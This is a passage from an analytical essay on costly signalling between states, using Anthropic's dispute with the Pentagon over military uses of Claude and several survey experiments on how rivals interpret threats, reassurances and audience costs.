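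This refusal comes closer to satisfying the separating condition than the restricted release or the pauses do. Anthropic knew that it would probably lose government business, and a company that did not care about the two limits would have had little reason to risk that. Other companies were willing to work with the Pentagon, and CSET's *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe* (2026) mentions the Pentagon's agreements with seven major technology companies to put AI into classified military systems. Admiration from customers and employees may have offset part of Anthropic's loss, but the company could not have been sure of that when it refused.

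However, the refusal showed only that Anthropic objected to two uses of its model, not to military work in general. The limit on surveillance protected Americans, so a Chinese analyst could not conclude that Anthropic would refuse to help spy on China.

The Pentagon also gave up something it wanted when it excluded Claude. Before the February meeting, a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now." The department would not have excluded the model if it had been content with Anthropic's limits. A rival can infer that Hegseth's Pentagon highly values using AI without restrictions from its suppliers, but not that it plans to start a war or let machines choose targets. A cautious defence secretary might also object to a company deciding how the armed forces may use a weapon.

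The case is still in court. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge, arguing that the panel had given the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the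 panel's ruling stood.

The litigation bears on how much a rival could rely on a company's limits. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk, but Anthropic told a court that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios. If Anthropic is right, its limits existed only in the contract. They could have given it grounds to sue or end the agreement, but they could not have stopped an American commander from using Claude to guide an autonomous weapon.

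CSET argues that commitments on AI are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. When the messages conflict, as they did here, a rival should give most weight to the message from whoever will make the decision it is trying to predict. If China wants to know whether the United States would use autonomous weapons over Taiwan, the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use is better evidence than Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. The refusal could still make such weapons slower or more expensive to build if Anthropic's model was better than the alternatives.

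The quarrel is also evidence against the assumption Chinese researchers made about DeepMind. A government and a company that staged a disagreement to make their country look less threatening would be unlikely to keep it up through months of litigation while the company lost business and the armed forces lost a model they needed. A Chinese analyst who followed the case would have good reason not to treat Anthropic's next announcement as a message from the US government.

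The outcome could affect what rivals learn from other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If the ruling stands, companies that dislike the Pentagon's terms may accept them anyway, and acceptance will no longer show rivals which companies are eager to build weapons. If the full court overturns it, the Pentagon will find it harder to punish a company for setting limits, and foreign governments will have more reason to expect those limits to last.

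## How people on the receiving side judge costly signals

A government that receives a costly signal has to work out who would have been willing to send it. The theory assumes it does this correctly and updates its beliefs as much as the evidence warrants. But a rival could know exactly what an announcement cost and still ignore it, or read more into it than the sender intended, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo. Political scientists have tested the assumption mainly through survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a story and researchers compare their answers. Historians have looked for evidence of it in records of past crises.

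### Four kinds of cost in one survey

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online to compare sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs. All read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then learned that the threat carried one of these kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible-cost version, X would recover the full amount if it carried out its threat.

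Respondents judged how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed. Quek scored their answers from 0 for "very unlikely" to 6 for "very likely", with these averages:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost | Change from no cost to high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (not statistically significant) |
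| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only if X could recover it. For the other three kinds of cost, the average score was slightly lower at low cost than at no cost, but none of these drops was statistically significant. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's idea that a small signal reveals a lack of resolve, because respondents could tell from the scale that X could have paid 10 but had paid only 2. Another possible explanation is that respondents assumed a bluffer would pay 2 but not 10. They would then have learned nothing from the low cost and a good deal from the high cost, as the separating condition implies. A clear drop at low cost would have favoured Fearon's explanation, but these drops are too small to decide between the two.

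On either explanation, a government that makes a half-hearted display, such as releasing a short film of its drones when it could have invited foreign officers to watch a trial, should not expect to look more determined than one that only makes a threat. In practice, its rivals would have no scale from 0 to 10, so they would have to guess how much more it could have done.

Installment costs had the weakest effect. Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender has yet to pay, and a receiver may also doubt that the sender will ever pay them. Announcements such as Replicator may therefore be weak signals, because most of the cost lay in future budgets.

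The scores measure whether respondents expected X to fight, not how much they thought X cared about the territory. Reducible and tied-hands costs both change X's incentives, so respondents could have expected war without learning anything about X's original resolve. Quek adds that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain, so a reducible cost might make X's leaders more determined. Sunk and installment costs don't change X's incentives, so they are a cleaner test of whether people infer resolve from a cost. A high sunk cost raised the scores, while a high installment cost had no clear effect.

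The wording of the survey also strongly affected the scores. When the cost was zero, all four versions described the same situation, yet average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned respondents to the versions at random, so most of that 1.34-point gap probably came from the phrasing. The gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for three of the four kinds of signal. The reducible-cost version had the lowest score at zero cost, which accounts for some of its large rise. At high cost, it scored almost the same as the tied-hands version.

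Before respondents read about the dispute, Quek told them that countries can signal their intentions and that these signals can be costless or costly. An official watching a rival's film gets no such reminder, so the survey may overstate how much attention people pay to cost.

### When receivers have something to lose

People who answer a survey lose nothing by misjudging Country X. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports earlier experiments in which participants played a signalling game with real incentives. One player could make a threat, and another decided whether to yield. Quek randomly assigned high or low resolve to the players who could make threats. Sending a costly threat meant giving up 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and Quek chose the payoffs so that, in theory, only players with high resolve would send one.

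The senders behaved broadly as the theory predicts, since resolved players were more likely to pay. The receivers did not, since they yielded about as often to a free threat as to one that carried a sunk cost. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers in an online game and 56 per cent in a laboratory game at MIT.

This result is stronger evidence against the theory than the weak effect of low costs in the later survey. In the survey, nobody knew what X stood to gain, so a cost of 2 may have been uninformative. In the game it was informative, and the receivers had a reason to use the information. They might have responded to a larger sacrifice, as the survey respondents did, but Quek's games did not include one.

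A receiver can also conclude that an attack has become more likely and still refuse to yield, because the territory is worth the risk. A high sunk cost could therefore change a rival's opinion, as it did in the survey, without changing its behavior.

Quek calls the result a sender-receiver gap. The gap could be dangerous in a real crisis because a sender that has made a sacrifice is likely to think its message is clear. Suppose Washington reveals a secret weapon to warn Beijing away from Taiwan. American officials know how reluctant they were to give up the secret, and may assume their Chinese counterparts know it too. If Beijing then continues its preparations, Washington could mistake a failure to understand the warning for a decision to defy it.

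### Hostile signals and friendly ones

Receivers may also apply different standards to threats and to gestures of goodwill. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) used a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, describing another state as either mobilising part of its army or removing part of it. Respondents saw mobilising even a small proportion as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see removing even a large proportion as conciliatory. Kim attributes this to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good news.

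However, some of the difference could be reasonable. A state that sends its troops home can bring them back, and the troops that remain may still be enough for an attack. An aggressive state also has a motive to fake a withdrawal. Suppose that in a given situation 50 per cent of hostile states and 5 per cent of peaceful ones would mobilise, while 50 per cent of peaceful states would withdraw troops and 25 per cent of hostile ones would fake a withdrawal. An observer who initially thinks the two types equally likely should then be 91 per cent sure that a state that mobilises is hostile, but only 67 per cent sure that a state that withdraws is peaceful. To show that bias is the whole explanation, a researcher would have to describe a withdrawal that a hostile state could not easily reverse, such as one in which inspectors watch the tanks being cut up, and find that respondents still dismissed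 it.

American officials were similarly slow to believe Gorbachev in 1988, though they had better grounds for caution than Kim's respondents.

Whether rivals' suspicion is bias or prudence, one alarming display of military AI could outweigh several promises from a state that wants to reassure them. If Chinese officials react as Kim's respondents did, Hegseth's AI strategy will have alarmed them more than the American declaration on responsible use reassured them, even if Washington meant both equally.

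### What the receiver believed beforehand

People can respond differently to the same costly signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They theorised that people readily accept evidence that suits their general outlook and look for faults in evidence that doesn't, which political psychologists call motivated scepticism. The respondents who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals pushed Americans' views further apart.

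Under the theory of costly signalling, a sacrifice by a government should usually bring observers' estimates of its sincerity closer together. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign government is sincere, and another thinks there is a 70 per cent chance. The government then makes a sacrifice that a sincere government would be four times as likely to make as an insincere one. If both observers accept that ratio, their estimates should rise to 63 and 90 per cent, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 27. But if the suspicious observer decides that an insincere government would have been just as likely to make the sacrifice, that estimate stays at 30 per cent while the other rises to 90, and the gap widens to 60 points.

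This evidence alone does not show that suspicious observers are irrational, since it is often a matter of judgement which senders would have refused to send such a costly signal. But a sender cannot choose which officials will read its signal, and those with the most power to order an attack may be among the most suspicious. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about the outlook of the person it hopes to convince.

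Some evidence suggests that elected politicians differ in the same way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the politicians thought a state was, and both affected the public's judgments too. These results support the theory more than Quek's games do. But the politicians varied considerably in how credible they found the signals, and this variation followed their general attitudes to foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

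Experience may not help leaders judge an adversary's signals, even though veterans have seen more bluffs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, cite Yarhi-Milo's earlier finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers respond to an adversary's attempts at reassurance, argues that the theory of costly signalling cannot explain why policymakers believe some attempts and not others.

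Receivers also look at much more than the signal. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a case at once to measure how much each one matters. About 2,000 American adults judged the resolve of countries in imaginary disputes. They gave weight to costly signals, but also to military capabilities, the stakes and each country's past behavior. According to Takei and colleagues, the results largely held among members of the Knesset.

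The weight that people gave to capabilities matters most for announcements of military AI. People who associate strength with resolve could see a film of a drone swarm and conclude that its owner is more determined, although a bluffer could have released the same film. Their conclusion may be reasonable, since a state that expects to win is more likely to stand firm. An announcement could therefore influence a rival's judgement of intent without meeting the separating condition. But the sender would have little control over that influence, and a government that wanted to look strong but restrained could look strong and aggressive instead.

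### The dispute over audience costs

Scholars have argued about audience costs more than any other form of tied hands. These costs can make a threat credible only if the rival takes them into account. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for signs of this in a dozen great-power crises and wrote in 2012, in a passage Quek quotes, that it was hard to find any case in which audience costs played "much of a role at all".

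The Cuban Missile Crisis is a particularly awkward case for audience cost theory because Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech as an example when he introduced the idea in 1994. Takei and colleagues cite Trachtenberg's evidence that Khrushchev did not give serious thought to American domestic politics. They also cite Snyder and Borghard, who found that Khrushchev behaved as if he did not understand the political damage Kennedy would suffer at home if he retreated. If so, the speech may have limited Kennedy's options without Khrushchev noticing.

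Takei and colleagues tested whether people in a threatened country expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home for not carrying out a threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base. In some versions, the leader of Country A threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw, then did nothing when it refused. In others, the leader made no threat and did nothing. Respondents said whether they thought Country A's own people would approve.

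The empty threat reduced the share who expected approval by 28.6 percentage points, so Americans expected a foreign public to punish a leader for bluffing. Respondents expected much the same reaction whether Country A was a democracy (a drop of 27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points), although political scientists have often argued that democracies can make more credible threats because voters can remove a leader. If real receivers think like this, a Chinese leader could commit himself by making a threat about as well as an American president could.

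The survey is weaker evidence that audience costs make threats believable. Before respondents learned how the dispute ended, Takei and colleagues asked them how likely an attack was if the United States stayed. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. But the researchers compared a threat with no threat, and any threat might make people more worried. To isolate audience costs, they would have needed to compare a public threat with one the leader could drop without anybody at home finding out.

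Respondents also considered Country A's public because they were asked about it. Khrushchev had no such prompt, and he had many other things to think about in October 1962. It is quite possible that people understand audience costs when they think about them, but that leaders in a crisis seldom think about them.

Takei and colleagues separately reply to the historians that crises are a misleading sample. Suppose 100 leaders each make a demand, and 50 of them would suffer badly at home for retreating. The other side gives way at once to 40 of these 50 and to 10 of the others. The remaining 50 disputes grow into crises, and only 10 of them involve a leader who faces high audience costs. A historian who studied those 50 crises would find little evidence of audience costs, even though these costs had prevented 30 of the original disputes from becoming crises.

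This is a good reason not to treat Trachtenberg's dozen cases as proof that audience costs never matter, but it works less well for Cuba. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles after Kennedy had spoken on television, so if the speech worked by making it harder for Kennedy to back down, Soviet records of that decision ought to contain some sign of it. The argument also needs evidence from disputes that ended early, with records showing that officials gave way because they thought retreat would be too damaging for the other leader.

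President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria illustrates how a threat can be costly for the sender to abandon and still fail to persuade the receiver. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee recount in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations* how Obama called the movement or use of chemical weapons a "red line". When it became clear about a year later that the Syrian government had used them, he chose a diplomatic solution over force, and he later acknowledged that backing down had hurt him politically. The Syrian government either had not expected backing down to hurt him or had not expected the prospect of that harm to make him use force.

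Kenealy and colleagues suggest that receivers also ask whether a signal was a mistake. Obama's remark was reportedly unscripted, and it followed a series of rushed meetings. A leader who has not thought about the consequences of following through reveals little by promising to do so. The separating condition assumes that the sender knew those consequences. Kenealy and colleagues therefore expect signals to be more believable when they come from experienced leaders who have had time to think, especially when the decision is difficult. A pilot experiment gave this idea some support, which they describe as suggestive.

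If they are right, announcements about AI have a further weakness as signals. A government may not know how well a new system will work in a war, or how much a rival could learn from seeing it. It could give away something valuable without realising it, and a rival that suspected this would have no reason to treat the loss as a deliberate sacrifice.

### From survey respondents to governments

Most of the people in these experiments were ordinary Americans reading about imaginary countries. Takei and colleagues give three reasons for studying the public instead of officials. Studies of officials are usually too small to detect modest effects, officials and the public have given similar answers in related work, and public opinion can influence foreign policy. The second reason relies heavily on evidence from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The third is weaker for China, whose leaders do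 not face competitive elections, although experiments in China and Russia suggest that citizens disapprove of leaders who back down.

The officials who have taken part in these studies are not the ones who would interpret an American signal in Beijing or a Chinese one in Washington. Israeli politicians live with frequent military threats and may judge them differently from politicians elsewhere. Governments also judge signals through organisations. An intelligence agency might correct an individual's bias by checking a claim against other evidence, or reinforce it by giving a suspicious leader more reasons to be suspicious. Surveys of individuals can't show which is more common.

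Quek deliberately kept the survey abstract, because real events mix several kinds of cost and people already have opinions about real countries. This makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the answers, but it removes the task that the receiver of an AI announcement would find hardest, which is estimating the cost. Respondents learned the exact cost and had no reason to doubt it, while officials would have to estimate it from a film that the sender had edited.

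None of these experiments tested a disclosure of AI capability. The closest are Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys about automated nuclear launch, which varied who controlled a weapon rather than what a state had revealed about its abilities. Xiao's study of AlphaGo concerns a real display of AI, but it did not measure beliefs about American intentions.

A simple experiment could test whether officials infer intent from capability alone. Researchers could show officials the same footage of a drone swarm, but tell one group that the owner lost nothing by releasing it, another that the release exposed a weakness the owner could not repair, and a third that foreign inspectors had also confirmed that weakness. They could then ask separately how well the swarm works, how much its owner cares about the disputed territory, and whether the officials would advise their own government to give way. If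 the footage raised estimates of how much the owner cares by as much when the release caused no loss as when it caused a large one, officials would be inferring intent from capability, and accepting a greater loss to make an announcement would not make it more convincing.
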